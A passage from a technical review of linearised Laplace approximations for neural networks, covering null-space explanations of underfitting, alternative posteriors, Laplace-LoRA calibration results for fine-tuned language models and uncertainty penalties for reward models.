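The output at $x = 1$ is 1 for every $K$. A single training point at $x = 1$ leaves $2K-1$ of the $2K$ directions null. If $\delta = 1$, the null-space part gives the real output a mean of 0.5 and a variance of $(2K-1)/2$.

| Weights | Null directions | Standard deviation of the real output at the training input | Same for the linearised output |
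|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 20 | 19 | 3.1 | 0 |
| 200 | 199 | 10.0 | 0 |
| 2,000 | 1,999 | 31.6 | 0 |

The growth depends on keeping the same $\delta$ as the network gets wider. Raising $\delta$ in proportion to $K$ would stop it but also shrink the linearised predictive's uncertainty towards zero. Roy and colleagues note the same trade-off in practice, where a large prior precision reduces underfitting in the sampled predictive but removes nearly all of its uncertainty.

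Their main experiments used a network of 44,000 weights for MNIST and FashionMNIST and one of about 270,000 for CIFAR-10. They computed the leading eigenvectors of the GGN with the Lanczos algorithm, which needs only matrix-vector products, and ran it for 2,000 iterations on the smaller network and 5,000 on the larger. They treated all other directions as null, so the null-space part accounts for at least 95% of the total variance in the smaller network and at least 98% in the larger.

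These networks are not overparameterised, however, if we compare the number of parameters with the number of training outputs. The standard MNIST training set has 60,000 images and ten classes, which gives 600,000 outputs, and CIFAR-10 has 500,000. A large exact null space is therefore not guaranteed in either case. But the networks do have many directions whose curvature $\lambda_i$ is far below $\delta$, so the variance along them, $1/(\lambda_i+\delta)$, is almost $1/\delta$. The explanation still holds approximately, but the cancellation in the linearised network is also approximate rather than exact.

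### Evidence that the null space is to blame

In the most direct test, Roy and colleagues fitted a network with two hidden layers of ten units to a sine curve. The network was small enough for them to compute the GGN exactly. They sampled weights from the whole Gaussian and from each part separately, then used them in the original network. The null-space part produced the excess uncertainty at the training inputs. A small convolutional network on a two-class problem gave the same result.

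In a second test, they trained a small convolutional network on MNIST and built the GGN from subsets of the data. Using fewer examples lowers the rank and enlarges the null space. The sampled networks fitted the training data better as the rank rose, as the explanation predicts. But this test does not isolate the effect of the null space, because each example adds a term to the GGN with no negative eigenvalues. Leaving examples out can therefore only widen the Gaussian, including in directions outside the null space. Accuracy would probably rise with more examples even if the null space had no special effect.

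The image benchmark of Immer and colleagues provides better evidence, although it was not designed to test this. Damping, which removes variance mainly in directions that the data leave undetermined, was enough to restore the sampled predictive's accuracy on CIFAR-10 almost to the trained network's level. This is roughly what one would expect if variance in null or nearly null directions causes most of the loss in accuracy.

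### Walking along the curved surface

If straight steps cause the trouble, one remedy is to take short ones and correct the direction each time. The GGN supplies the direction, because it measures how far a small weight change $\epsilon$ moves the training predictions:

$$\sum_n \lVert f(x_n,\theta+\epsilon) - f(x_n,\theta)\rVert^2 \approx \epsilon^{\top}G(\theta)\,\epsilon.$$

This version is for regression with unit noise; other likelihoods add the weighting $\Lambda_n$. If the null direction is recomputed after each step, ten steps of length 0.1 along it give the two-weight network an output of 0.96, whereas a single step of length 1 gives 0.5.

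Roy and colleagues turn this into a posterior by making the walk random. Their "Laplace diffusion" draws a sample as follows:

1. Start at the trained weights $\theta^*$.
2. Compute the $k$ leading eigenvectors and eigenvalues of the GGN at the current weights.
3. Move by $\frac{1}{\sqrt T}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{\varepsilon_i}{\sqrt{\lambda_i+\delta}}\,u_i$, with fresh random numbers $\varepsilon_i$.
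4. Repeat the second and third steps until there have been $T$ moves, then run the original network with the final weights.

A single step of Roy and colleagues' diffusion, with the null directions included, gives exactly the Laplace Gaussian, so they describe linearised Laplace as a one-step version of their method. One step is enough for the linearised network because the weight settings that give the same training predictions form a plane.

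The version they tested moves only along the leading eigenvectors, so it follows the changing geometry and also discards the null-space variance. They compared it with sampled and linearised Laplace, using 20 samples for each. The table also includes the trained networks' scores from the paper's appendix.

| Dataset and measure | Trained network | Sampled | Linearised | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
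| MNIST, accuracy | 98.8% | 14.6% | 92.6% | 98.7% |
| MNIST, NLL | 0.042 | 3.812 | 0.306 | 0.042 |
| FashionMNIST, accuracy | 90.4% | 9.8% | 86.2% | 90.6% |
| FashionMNIST, NLL | 0.279 | 4.507 | 0.423 | 0.275 |
| CIFAR-10, accuracy | 91.3% | 71.7% | 86.3% | 90.5% |
| CIFAR-10, NLL | 0.333 | 0.997 | 0.614 | 0.345 |

The diffusion uses the original network and does not collapse, which strongly supports the idea that weight samples can work if they avoid the wrong directions. It is much less clear that the diffusion is a better posterior than linearised Laplace. All three methods shared one prior precision, which Roy and colleagues had tuned for the sampled predictive. The comparison between sampling and linearising is clean because both start from the same Gaussian, but the shared precision probably handicaps the linearised predictive. Its accuracy was four to six points below the trained network's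 here, whereas it roughly matched the trained network in the benchmark of Immer and colleagues, where it had its own prior precision.

The experiment also lacks an obvious baseline, ordinary one-step samples with the null-space part removed. Without it, one cannot tell whether recomputing the eigenvectors helps or whether the improvement comes entirely from discarding the null-space variance. The diffusion's lead on CIFAR-10 is not very stable, since a second set of results in the appendix gives it 88.9% accuracy and an NLL of 0.403.

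The diffusion is no real improvement on the trained network. Its NLL is the same or slightly worse on two datasets and better by 0.004 on the third. Its AUC for telling house numbers from CIFAR-10 images was 0.862, against 0.854 for the linearised predictive and 0.878 for the trained network. This isn't surprising, because the method discards the null-space variance, which contributes a lot at unfamiliar inputs.

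### Keeping only the null space

The opposite choice is to discard $v_{\text{fit}}$ and keep $v_{\text{null}}$. Miani, Roy and Hauberg (2024), in *Bayes without Underfitting*, propose the Gaussian

$$q_{\text{null}}(\theta) = \mathcal{N}\big(\theta^*,\ \delta^{-1}P_{\text{null}}\big), \qquad P_{\text{null}} = I - J^{\top}(JJ^{\top})^{-1}J,$$

and make predictions with the linearised network. The matrix $P_{\text{null}}$ projects any weight change onto the null space. Every sample then gives the trained network's own outputs at the training inputs, and different samples disagree elsewhere. The linearised posterior for regression turns into this one as the noise variance goes to zero, because $1/(\lambda_i+\delta)$ vanishes for every direction with positive curvature.

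Miani and colleagues present their method as a fix for underfitting. They argue that even linearised Laplace with the exact GGN underfits, because they prove that its variance at the training inputs is above zero. This uses the term loosely, since their own definition of underfitting compares the average prediction with the trained network's, and the two are identical for linearised outputs. Some variance at a training input is also appropriate when the labels are noisy, and they acknowledge that their method is best suited to data with almost no noise.

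The paper also proves that the covariance differs from the linearised Laplace covariance by at most $1/(\tau+\delta)$, where $\tau$ is the smallest positive eigenvalue of the GGN. This bound is small relative to the covariance only if $\tau$ is much larger than $\delta$. In trained networks the eigenvalues range over many orders of magnitude, so $\tau$ is likely to be tiny, which would make the bound about as large as the covariance.

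Sampling by inverting $JJ^{\top}$ directly is impractical because the matrix has $NC$ rows and columns, or 600,000 for MNIST. Miani and colleagues avoid this matrix with alternating projections, a method due to John von Neumann. A weight change preserves all the training predictions if and only if it preserves the predictions for every batch. They therefore draw a random vector, project it onto the null space of the first batch's Jacobian, then the second's, and so on, and repeat the cycle. With 16 images and ten classes per batch, the largest matrix to invert is 160 by 160.

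The three-weight regression example shows how this converges. Its training Jacobians are $(0,1,1)$ and $(1,0,1)$. Suppose the random vector is $(0,0,1)$, which raises only $b$. Removing its component along each Jacobian in turn gives $(-0.25,-0.5,0.25)$ after one round and $(-0.31,-0.38,0.31)$ after two. The limit is $(-\tfrac13,-\tfrac13,\tfrac13)$, which leaves both training predictions unchanged. Each round divides the error by four in this example, but convergence is slower when batches have nearly parallel Jacobians.

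The method needs little memory but a lot of computation. By the paper's estimate, $t$ iterations take about as long as $t$ epochs of training, and the main image experiments used 1,000 iterations.

### What the null-space posterior achieves

On MNIST, FashionMNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), the null-space posterior had the same accuracy and NLL as the trained network to three decimal places. It avoids underfitting but does not reduce overconfidence on ordinary test images. On CIFAR-10, the posterior and the trained network both had an average confidence of 95.2% and an accuracy of 89.4%.

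The parameter $\delta$ sets the size of the null-space variance, and Miani and colleagues choose it with a formula derived from the marginal likelihood. Their proof gives $\delta = r/\lVert\theta^*\rVert^2$, but the printed lemma has the reciprocal. If the experiments used the lemma's formula, correcting it could change the confidences. It would not change the out-of-distribution scores, because $\delta$ multiplies the variance at every input by the same factor, which preserves the ranking of the inputs.

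Those scores are more encouraging. Miani and colleagues ranked images by the largest variance among the logits and compared this with ranking them by the trained network's highest class probability. For a FashionMNIST network shown handwritten digits, using the variance raised the AUC from 0.714 to 0.861. The gains were small for a CIFAR-10 network (0.874 to 0.881 on house numbers) and absent for an SVHN network shown CIFAR-10 images.

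Miani and colleagues ran a harder test on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. They removed every image of a person who was bald, wore eyeglasses or had a moustache, trained a network of 3.9 million weights on the rest, and checked whether its uncertainty could be used to identify images from the missing groups. The table gives the AUC.

| Method | Bald | Eyeglasses | Moustache |
|---|---|---|---|
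| Trained network, largest logit | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| Linearised Laplace, diagonal | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| Linearised Laplace, low-rank GGN | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Null-space posterior | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.66 |

Removing $v_{\text{fit}}$ changes the result by only 0.01 or 0.02, so linearised Laplace with a good covariance already provides nearly all of the benefit. This makes sense, because both have the same null-space variance. The diagonal version does far worse.

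A related method needs no samples at all. If the columns of $U$ are an orthonormal basis for the directions with positive curvature, the null-space variance at a new input, summed over the outputs, is

$$\frac{1}{\delta}\Big(\lVert J(x)\rVert^2 - \lVert J(x)\,U\rVert^2\Big).$$

The obstacle is storing $U$, since each column has one entry per weight. Miani, Beretta and Hauberg used sketching, which multiplies each column by a random matrix to reduce its number of entries while nearly preserving its norm. In the CelebA test, this let the method use 1,000 directions in roughly the memory that the other low-rank methods needed for 300. Its scores were still 0.80, 0.74 and 0.64, the same as those of low-rank linearised Laplace.

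### A cheaper version that underfits

Projection takes a lot of computation when a network has many outputs. For such networks, Miani and colleagues replace each example's $C$ Jacobian rows with one row, the gradient of that example's loss. Samples then preserve the loss on each training example to first order, but not the predictions.

This constraint is much weaker because it fixes only one combination of the logits and leaves $C-1$ others free to change. Large changes in these affect the loss through the second-order terms. Underfitting therefore returned, even though the method starts from a guarantee against it. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 89.4% to 85.5%. NLL rose from 0.422 to 2.643 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.080 to 1.225 on MNIST.

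The paper's other figures do not support its claim that this version is better calibrated. On MNIST, its average confidence was 81.3% and its accuracy was 94.9%, a gap of nearly 14 percentage points, whereas the trained network's gap was under one point. The reported calibration errors cannot be the usual expected calibration error (ECE), because they are between 0.55 and 0.8 for networks whose confidence and accuracy are both far above 80% in most cases. The paper argues that the samples lower the probability of wrong classes and keep that of the true class, but the method can hold the true class's probability fixed only on training examples, where the label is known.

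The method scales to a 28-million-weight vision transformer trained on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, but it brought little benefit there. Accuracy was worse than the plain network's (71.6% compared with 72.6%), as was NLL (1.427 compared with 1.358), while the out-of-distribution AUC was slightly better (0.756 compared with 0.751).

### What KFAC and diagonal matrices break

The argument so far assumes that the Jacobians and the covariance have the same null space. A diagonal or KFAC matrix generally has a different one. Weight changes in the directions where it gives a large variance can then change the linearised training predictions, so the cancellation at the training inputs fails.

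The table shows the size of this effect for the network with $K$ linear hidden units, a noise variance of 0.01 and $\delta = 1$. The prior variance of the linearised output at the training input is 2, and the table lists the variance that remains after one observation there. The layer-by-layer column is computed from each layer's exact block of the GGN, without the correlations between layers. KFAC gives the same matrix here because there is only one training example.

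| Weights | Full GGN | Layer by layer | Diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 20 | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.18 |
| 200 | 0.010 | 0.020 | 1.0 |
| 2,000 | 0.010 | 0.020 | 1.8 |

With a diagonal matrix, the observation has less effect as the network grows, and the linearised predictive ends up nearly as uncertain at the training input as it would be without any data. Dropping only the correlations between layers merely doubles the variance. For one output and $L$ layers with exact blocks, the variance at a training input stays below $L\sigma^2$, compared with $P\sigma^2$ for a diagonal matrix. KFAC's blocks are only approximate when there are many examples, so this bound is only a guide, but it suggests why linearised predictions did well with KFAC and badly with diagonal matrices in the image benchmark.

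Sampling can work better with a cruder matrix. With 200 weights, the standard deviation of the real output at the training input is about 5 under the diagonal Gaussian and about 10 under the full one, because the diagonal matrix assigns less variance to the null directions. Immer and colleagues saw the same pattern when they switched from KFAC to diagonal covariances.

Roy and colleagues accept that these approximations break the invariance their argument depends on, and they observed that diagonal Laplace benefits less from linearisation. They doubt whether their framework should use such matrices. Miani and colleagues likewise point out that samples from diagonal and KFAC posteriors fall outside the null space, so these posteriors give positive variance at the training inputs even for noise-free data. Their benchmark does not isolate this effect, because the null-space posteriors used linearised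 predictions while the diagonal and last-layer baselines used the original network. The diagonal baseline therefore differs from the null-space posteriors in both the posterior approximation and the way predictions were made.

### Two explanations, one approximation

The null-space account and the consistency argument are compatible. The GGN linearises the network by dropping the term that contains the network's second derivatives, and the null space keeps the full prior variance only because the GGN drops that term.

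Suppose $(1,1)$ is the true MAP estimate for the two-weight ReLU network. Weight decay pulls the weights down, so the target must be $1+\delta\sigma^2$, which leaves a small residual. Along the null direction, the dropped term adds $\delta$ to the curvature, whatever the noise level. The full Hessian therefore has curvature $2\delta$ in this direction, which halves the variance of the Gaussian. For $\delta = 1$, averaging the network's actual output over this direction gives 0.76, compared with 0.56 without the dropped term.

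Matching the posterior to the original network, as the consistency argument implies we should, removes nearly half of the error in this example. The rest comes from fitting a straight Gaussian to a curved set of equally good weights, which consistency does not fix. The null-space account explains this remaining error and its growth with network size better than the consistency argument does. However, it cannot explain why the tanh classifier underfits, or be used to work out how large the exact null space must be before it matters.

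The two accounts also suggest different repairs. The consistency argument supports linearised predictions whatever the network's size. The null-space account supports them too, but it equally supports removing the null-space variance and sampling from the original network, as the diffusion does. Removing the variance preserves the fit on familiar inputs but loses the uncertainty in gaps between the data and on unfamiliar inputs. Linearising is better for anyone who wants error bars mainly in those regions, provided the covariance keeps enough of the GGN's correlations for the null-space part to cancel where there are data.

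## Fine-tuning a language model on little data: overconfidence as training goes on

The image classifiers in Immer and colleagues' benchmark were trained on tens of thousands of pictures and were only mildly overconfident, so the linearised predictive had little to improve. Overconfidence is a much bigger problem for a large language model fine-tuned on a few hundred or a few thousand questions. The model can memorise its training set, and further training then raises its confidence without improving its accuracy. *Bayesian low-rank adaptation for large language models* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2023) applies linearised Laplace to such models. The results for its method, Laplace-LoRA, are the most direct evidence that a linearised predictive can be far less overconfident than the network it linearises.

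### A small adapter with uncertain weights

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) fine-tunes a model without changing its original weights. It adds a small trainable correction to some of the weight matrices. If a layer multiplies its input $a$ by a fixed matrix $W_0$, the adapted layer computes

$$h = W_0a + BAa,$$

where $B$ has only $r$ columns and $A$ only $r$ rows. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and $r = 8$, the correction has 65,536 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in $W_0$. The whole adapter for LlaMA2-7B, a model with seven billion weights, has about six million.

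Yang and colleagues fine-tune the adapter in the usual way and then put a Gaussian over its weights only. They use KFAC, treating $A$ and $B$ as separate layers, and compress the larger KFAC matrix of each layer to save memory. Directions that the compression drops keep their full prior variance, so unlike some low-rank methods, it doesn't make the intervals too narrow.

For multiple-choice questions, only the logits of the permitted answers matter, so each question needs two to four backward passes instead of one for every possible next token.

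### What happens to the loss

The main experiment used LlaMA2-7B and six sets of questions, each with fewer than 10,000 training examples. WinoGrande, in small and medium versions, asks which of two options completes a sentence. ARC, in easy and challenging versions, and OpenBookQA contain science questions with four options. BoolQ has true-or-false questions about a passage. Yang and colleagues trained for 10,000 steps, saved the model every 1,000 steps and computed linearised predictions from each checkpoint.

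The plain model's NLL on held-out questions grew very large as training went on, while the linearised predictive's stayed far lower. The table shows the results after 5,000 steps, with the prior precision chosen by marginal likelihood, without validation data. The last column is a calculated baseline that keeps the plain model's answers but gives each one the same confidence, equal to the model's accuracy on the task, and divides the remaining probability equally among the other options.

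| Task (training examples) | Accuracy, plain | Accuracy, linearised | ECE, plain | ECE, linearised | NLL, plain | NLL, linearised | NLL, constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande small (640) | 67.4% | 67.3% | 0.312 | 0.021 | 3.15 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| ARC challenge (1,120) | 66.3% | 65.3% | 0.310 | 0.074 | 3.28 | 0.88 | 1.01 |
| ARC easy (2,250) | 84.7% | 85.1% | 0.134 | 0.054 | 1.26 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
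| WinoGrande medium (2,560) | 73.4% | 73.4% | 0.230 | 0.074 | 1.51 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| OpenBookQA (4,960) | 78.7% | 78.9% | 0.161 | 0.064 | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| BoolQ (9,430) | 86.1% | 86.1% | 0.040 | 0.021 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.40 |

The benefit is largest on the smallest datasets. With four questions per step, training had covered each WinoGrande-small question about 31 times by step 5,000, but each BoolQ question about twice. On WinoGrande small, the plain model was right 67% of the time, with an average confidence of about 99%. If its correct answers added almost nothing to the loss, it gave the correct option a probability of about one in 16,000 on a typical question it got wrong.

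The constant-confidence column puts these gains in perspective. On WinoGrande small, nearly all of the improvement from 3.15 to 0.60 comes from no longer being almost certain of everything, since a fixed confidence of 67% would already score 0.63. On WinoGrande medium the linearised predictive does worse than a fixed confidence. On the other four tasks it does clearly better, so there its confidence does help to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. (The baseline has a slight advantage, because it uses the accuracy on the test questions themselves.)

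### How logit variance lowers confidence

Laplace-LoRA leaves the fine-tuned weights and the mean logits unchanged, so it can lower confidence only by averaging over the variance in the logits. With two options, confidence depends only on the difference between their logits. In the WinoGrande-small example, a typical wrong answer has a logit about 9.7 higher than the correct answer's. Under the probit approximation, confidence in the wrong answer falls towards 50% as the variance $v$ of that difference grows.

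| Variance $v$ | Probability of the favoured option | Loss if it is right | Loss if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.99% | 0.00 | 9.7 |
| 100 | 82% | 0.20 | 1.7 |
| 470 | 67% | 0.40 | 1.1 |

Averaging greatly reduces the loss on wrong answers and slightly increases it on right ones. This lowers the overall loss when a third of the answers are wrong and the model is nearly certain of every answer. But to bring the confidence down to 67%, the logit difference needs a standard deviation of about 22, more than twice the difference itself.

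The posterior can be this wide because the loss flattens as the model becomes confident on its training set. With two options, each training example is weighted in the GGN by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct answer. This factor falls from 0.09 at $p = 0.9$ to 0.0001 at $p = 0.9999$. As the model memorises its training set, the curvature therefore tends to fall and the Gaussian tends to widen, unless the Jacobians grow enough to compensate.

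The choice of prior precision can widen it further. Setting the derivative of the approximate marginal likelihood with respect to $\delta$ to zero gives

$$\delta = \frac{1}{\lVert\theta^*\rVert^2}\sum_i\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\delta},$$

where $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the GGN. Larger trained weights and smaller curvature both reduce $\delta$. This probably explains why the linearised NLL stays low while the plain model's climbs: the further training pushes up the confidence, the more variance the method adds. Yang and colleagues do not test this explanation directly.

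But the formula assumes that the trained weights are a MAP estimate under the prior in question. Yang and colleagues set weight decay to zero, so their weights are not. *Prior Predictive Matching for Bayesian LoRA* (2026) estimates a prior precision before fine-tuning and compares it with the one that marginal likelihood selects. The selected precision was orders of magnitude smaller than the estimate when the adapters were trained without a prior, but close to it when they were trained under the estimated prior. Some of the variance in Laplace-LoRA may therefore come from applying the formula to weights trained without the prior it assumes. However, training under a prior reduced accuracy on the smallest training sets.

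Softening the predictions reduces overconfidence, but it can't correct a bad ranking of the answers. An extreme case is RoBERTa-base, an older and much smaller language model, on the two-option task WNLI. After 5,000 steps it was right only 22.5% of the time, far below chance. The linearised predictive had exactly the same accuracy. It lowered the NLL from 3.10 to 1.38, which is still twice the 0.69 from giving each option a probability of 50%.

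The linearised predictive can also soften predictions too much. On ARC easy with another model, Mistral-7B, it reduced NLL from 0.75 to 0.48 but raised ECE from 0.085 to 0.216. Its accuracy was 89.4%, so overconfidence can account for at most 0.106 of that ECE, and the rest must come from underconfident predictions.

### Early stopping and simpler remedies

Stopping training early, the obvious alternative, would improve NLL and ECE, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. But it would also lose some accuracy, because accuracy peaked surprisingly late in training, when the plain model was already very overconfident.

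A second experiment shows roughly how much early stopping achieves by itself. Yang and colleagues held out 20% of the training data and used it to choose the checkpoint with the best accuracy and to tune the prior precision. On ARC easy, OpenBookQA and ARC challenge, the plain model's NLL was lower at this checkpoint than at step 5,000 in the first experiment, by 85%, 76% and 68% of the total reduction from stopping and linearising together. On WinoGrande small the figure was only 16%, and on WinoGrande medium and BoolQ the plain model's NLL was worse than at step 5,000. These percentages are approximate because the second experiment also trained on less data. Stopping at the lowest validation NLL would presumably reduce NLL more, though with lower accuracy.

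The next table gives the NLL of several methods at the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy. The checkpoint ensemble averages predictions from different stages of the same training run.

| Task | Plain | Dropout | Checkpoint ensemble | Temperature scaling | Last-layer Laplace | Linearised, all adapter weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande small | 2.75 | 2.54 | 1.31 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
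| ARC challenge | 1.64 | 1.55 | 1.64 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| ARC easy | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| WinoGrande medium | 2.43 | 2.12 | 1.89 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| BoolQ | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.34 |

The linearised predictive has the lowest NLL on every task, but temperature scaling, which tunes one number, achieves at least about 85% of the same reduction in NLL on five of the six. Most of the benefit therefore comes from making all predictions less confident, and only a small part from differences in uncertainty between questions. Laplace-LoRA is more useful in practice when there is no validation data, because it can be tuned using the marginal likelihood instead, while temperature scaling can't.

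Last-layer Laplace does nearly as well here, but only because its prior precision was tuned on validation data. When the prior precision was chosen by marginal likelihood instead, the logit variances were much smaller and the method performed poorly. Yang and colleagues traced almost all the variance of the full method to the earlier layers. The last-layer method can imitate this variance when tuned on validation data, by making its few weights extremely uncertain.

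The linearised predictive's advantage was also smaller on RoBERTa-base. Dropout or the checkpoint ensemble matched or beat it on all six text-classification tasks when there was no validation set. On RoBERTa-large, linearised Laplace had the best or equal-best NLL on five of the six tasks.

Yang and colleagues gave the model fine-tuned on OpenBookQA a harder test, exam questions in other subjects. On law questions, the full linearised method reduced NLL from 1.81 to 1.68, and the last-layer version reduced it to 1.49. Both scores are worse than the 1.39 obtained by assigning 25% to each of the four options. The full method's uncertainty evidently did not rise enough on material so far from the training data.

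### No test against sampled weights

These results compare linearised predictions with those of the plain model, so they don't isolate the effect of linearising. That would require comparing the linearised predictive with a sampled predictive from the same Gaussian. Yang and colleagues don't run this comparison, and instead justify linearising by citing earlier work, including studies by Foong, Immer and Daxberger and their colleagues.

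In an appendix to their paper, "Monte Carlo sampling" means sampling logits from the linearised model, so the appendix doesn't provide such a test. It compares four ways of averaging the softmax over the Gaussian distribution of these logits: sampling with the full covariance between logits, sampling with independent logits, the probit approximation, and the Laplace bridge, which converts the Gaussian into a distribution over class probabilities. Sampling with the full covariance had the highest accuracy throughout and was among the best on NLL.

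The covariance matters because the softmax depends only on differences between logits:

$$\mathrm{Var}[f_a-f_b] = \mathrm{Var}[f_a]+\mathrm{Var}[f_b]-2\,\mathrm{Cov}[f_a,f_b].$$

Suppose two logits each have a variance of 100 and a correlation of 0.9. Their difference has a variance of 20, but treating the logits as independent makes it 200. With a mean difference of 5, the favoured option should have a probability of about 84%, but ignoring the correlation lowers it to 64%.

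Sampled adapter weights will probably underfit, for two reasons. First, multiplying $B$ by a number and dividing $A$ by the same number leaves $BA$ unchanged. The same symmetry made sampled predictions poor in the two-weight ReLU network. Second, the adapter's effect is a product of two uncertain matrices, so large independent errors in both multiply each other. Linearisation is therefore a sensible choice, though this argument is by analogy.

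It is also uncertain whether the linear approximation is accurate for such a wide Gaussian. In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026), a penalty on moving away from the pretrained weights brought a RoBERTa model with LoRA closer to its linear approximation. On one task, the strongest penalty reduced the distance between their outputs from 1.47 to 1.06, though accuracy fell from about 80% to 75%. That approximation is centred on the weights before fine-tuning, and the experiment tests it only at weights reached during training. A Gaussian wide enough to change logit differences by 20 may include weights much further away.

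### Newer methods and models

Later methods learn a distribution over the adapter during fine-tuning instead of adding one afterwards. BLoB (2024) trains the means and variances of the adapter weights together. *Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) puts distributions on small matrices that generate the two LoRA factors. In that paper's comparison on LlaMA2-7B, BLoB has a lower NLL than Laplace-LoRA on all six tasks, by between 0.01 and 0.12. BLoB is also more accurate on most of them, so part of the gain comes from better answers.

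Bayesian-LoRA has a lower NLL than Laplace-LoRA on four tasks and a higher one on both versions of WinoGrande, but the two methods were not compared under the same conditions. The Laplace-LoRA figures are identical to those published by Yang and colleagues, which come from checkpoints chosen by accuracy. Lin and colleagues chose checkpoints for Bayesian-LoRA by validation NLL and trained it with label smoothing, which replaces the 100% target for the correct answer with a slightly lower one. Both choices reduce overconfidence without any Bayesian averaging.

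The tests on mathematical problems use newer models, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen3-30B. Here NLL and ECE assess the probabilities the model gives to the written reasoning, while accuracy measures whether the final answer is correct.

| Method | Qwen2.5-14B: NLL | ECE | Accuracy | Qwen3-30B: NLL | ECE | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 2.17 | 0.122 | 49.8% | 1.10 | 0.090 | 61.8% |
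| Temperature scaling | 1.96 | 0.107 | 49.9% | 1.02 | 0.089 | 61.7% |
| BLoB | 1.21 | 0.084 | 47.2% | 0.99 | 0.072 | 60.4% |
| Laplace-LoRA | 0.81 | 0.071 | 49.8% | 0.90 | 0.071 | 61.8% |
| Bayesian-LoRA | 0.51 | 0.058 | 51.1% | 0.72 | 0.063 | 61.9% |

Laplace-LoRA comes second on both models, ahead of BLoB, and keeps the plain model's accuracy. Temperature scaling does poorly, which is odd given how well it did on LlaMA2-7B. This may be because uncertainty varies much more from token to token in written reasoning than between multiple-choice questions, or because the temperature was badly tuned. The table has no error ranges, so small differences mean little.

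A rerun of Yang and colleagues' public code, reported in *C-LoRA* (2025), gave substantially worse results than the published ones, especially on OpenBookQA and BoolQ. Lin and colleagues found that Yang and colleagues' method also took about 4.4 times as long as the plain model at inference, compared with 2.8 times for Bayesian-LoRA with four samples. *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the need for backward passes at prediction time is an obstacle where computing resources are limited.

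Laplace-LoRA is still a standard baseline. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle several kinds of input, includes it with linearised predictions, and so does *Robust Langevin Sampling under State-Dependent Heavy-Tailed Noise with Applications to LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026). The 2023 result remains evidence that linearised Laplace greatly reduces overconfidence after fine-tuning, but methods that learn the uncertainty during training now often score better.

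### Uncertainty as a penalty on reward

In multiple-choice tests, lowering a model's confidence hardly changes which answer it ranks first. With reward models, developers can use uncertainty specifically to change the ranking. A reward model scores a language model's responses, and developers train it on pairs of responses in which people preferred one to the other. It gives response $y_1$ to prompt $x$ a probability $s(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))$ of being preferred to $y_2$, where $r$ is the reward and $s$ is the logistic function.

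Best-of-$n$ sampling uses the reward model to score $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest score. When $n$ is large, that response may score highest because of an error in the reward model, a problem called reward overoptimisation. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example from reinforcement learning, in which a response that kept repeating the same few words scored 7.1 with the reward model and −0.9 with a more reliable one.

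Their remedy is to subtract a penalty based on the linearised variance $\Lambda(x,y)$ of the reward:

$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,y) - k\,\Lambda(x,y).$$

Suppose one response has a reward of 3.0 and a variance of 0.25, and another has a reward of 3.5 and a variance of 4. Subtracting $k$ times the variance, with $k = 0.5$, gives adjusted rewards of 2.9 and 1.5, so the first response now ranks higher. If every response had the same variance, the ranking would not change, so this tests whether the variance is larger for responses with misleading rewards. They also try the standard deviation in place of the variance.

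The experiment used a reward model with 70 million weights. A "gold" reward model with seven billion weights provided the training labels and the final scores. A third model generated 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. Without a penalty, the gold score of the selected responses began to fall once $n$ became large. The penalty reduced this overoptimisation. An ensemble of reward models also did much better than a single one, and adding the Laplace penalty improved it further. Yang and colleagues present these results only as plots. They extend the claim to reinforcement learning in their conclusion, but their results section covers only best-of-$n$ sampling.

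Penalising the variance worked perhaps slightly better than penalising the standard deviation. One possible reason is that preference data compare only responses to the same prompt, so they do not determine a shift that raises the reward of every response to a prompt equally. If uncertainty about this shift is independent of the other uncertainty, it adds the same amount to every response's variance, which leaves the ranking under the variance penalty unchanged. But it shrinks the differences between standard deviations. For example, variances of 1 and 4 give standard deviations that differ by 1, but adding 100 to both variances reduces that difference to about 0.15.

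The ensemble penalty also leaves out how much the members disagree. It averages their rewards and computes the variance of that average from each member's own Laplace variance, assuming the members are independent. Five members with a variance of 1 each therefore give a combined variance of 0.2, whether or not their rewards agree. Including the disagreement might make the penalty more effective.

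*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) cites these penalties among its motivations but instead infers a distribution over rewards from a few demonstrations. The gold scores in the best-of-$n$ experiment measure agreement with a larger reward model, so the experiment doesn't test whether people would prefer the responses selected with the Laplace penalty.

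## Fitting the posterior to more data: when the linearised predictive itself overfits

The fine-tuned language models had fewer than 10,000 training examples each, and their logit variances stayed large. With larger training sets, the variance can become too small. Deng, Zhou and Zhu computed a trained network's posterior from more and more of its training images in *Accelerated Linearized Laplace Approximation for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2022). Held-out predictions improved at first and then got worse. They call this an overfitting issue of linearised Laplace.

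### Fixed networks, growing subsets

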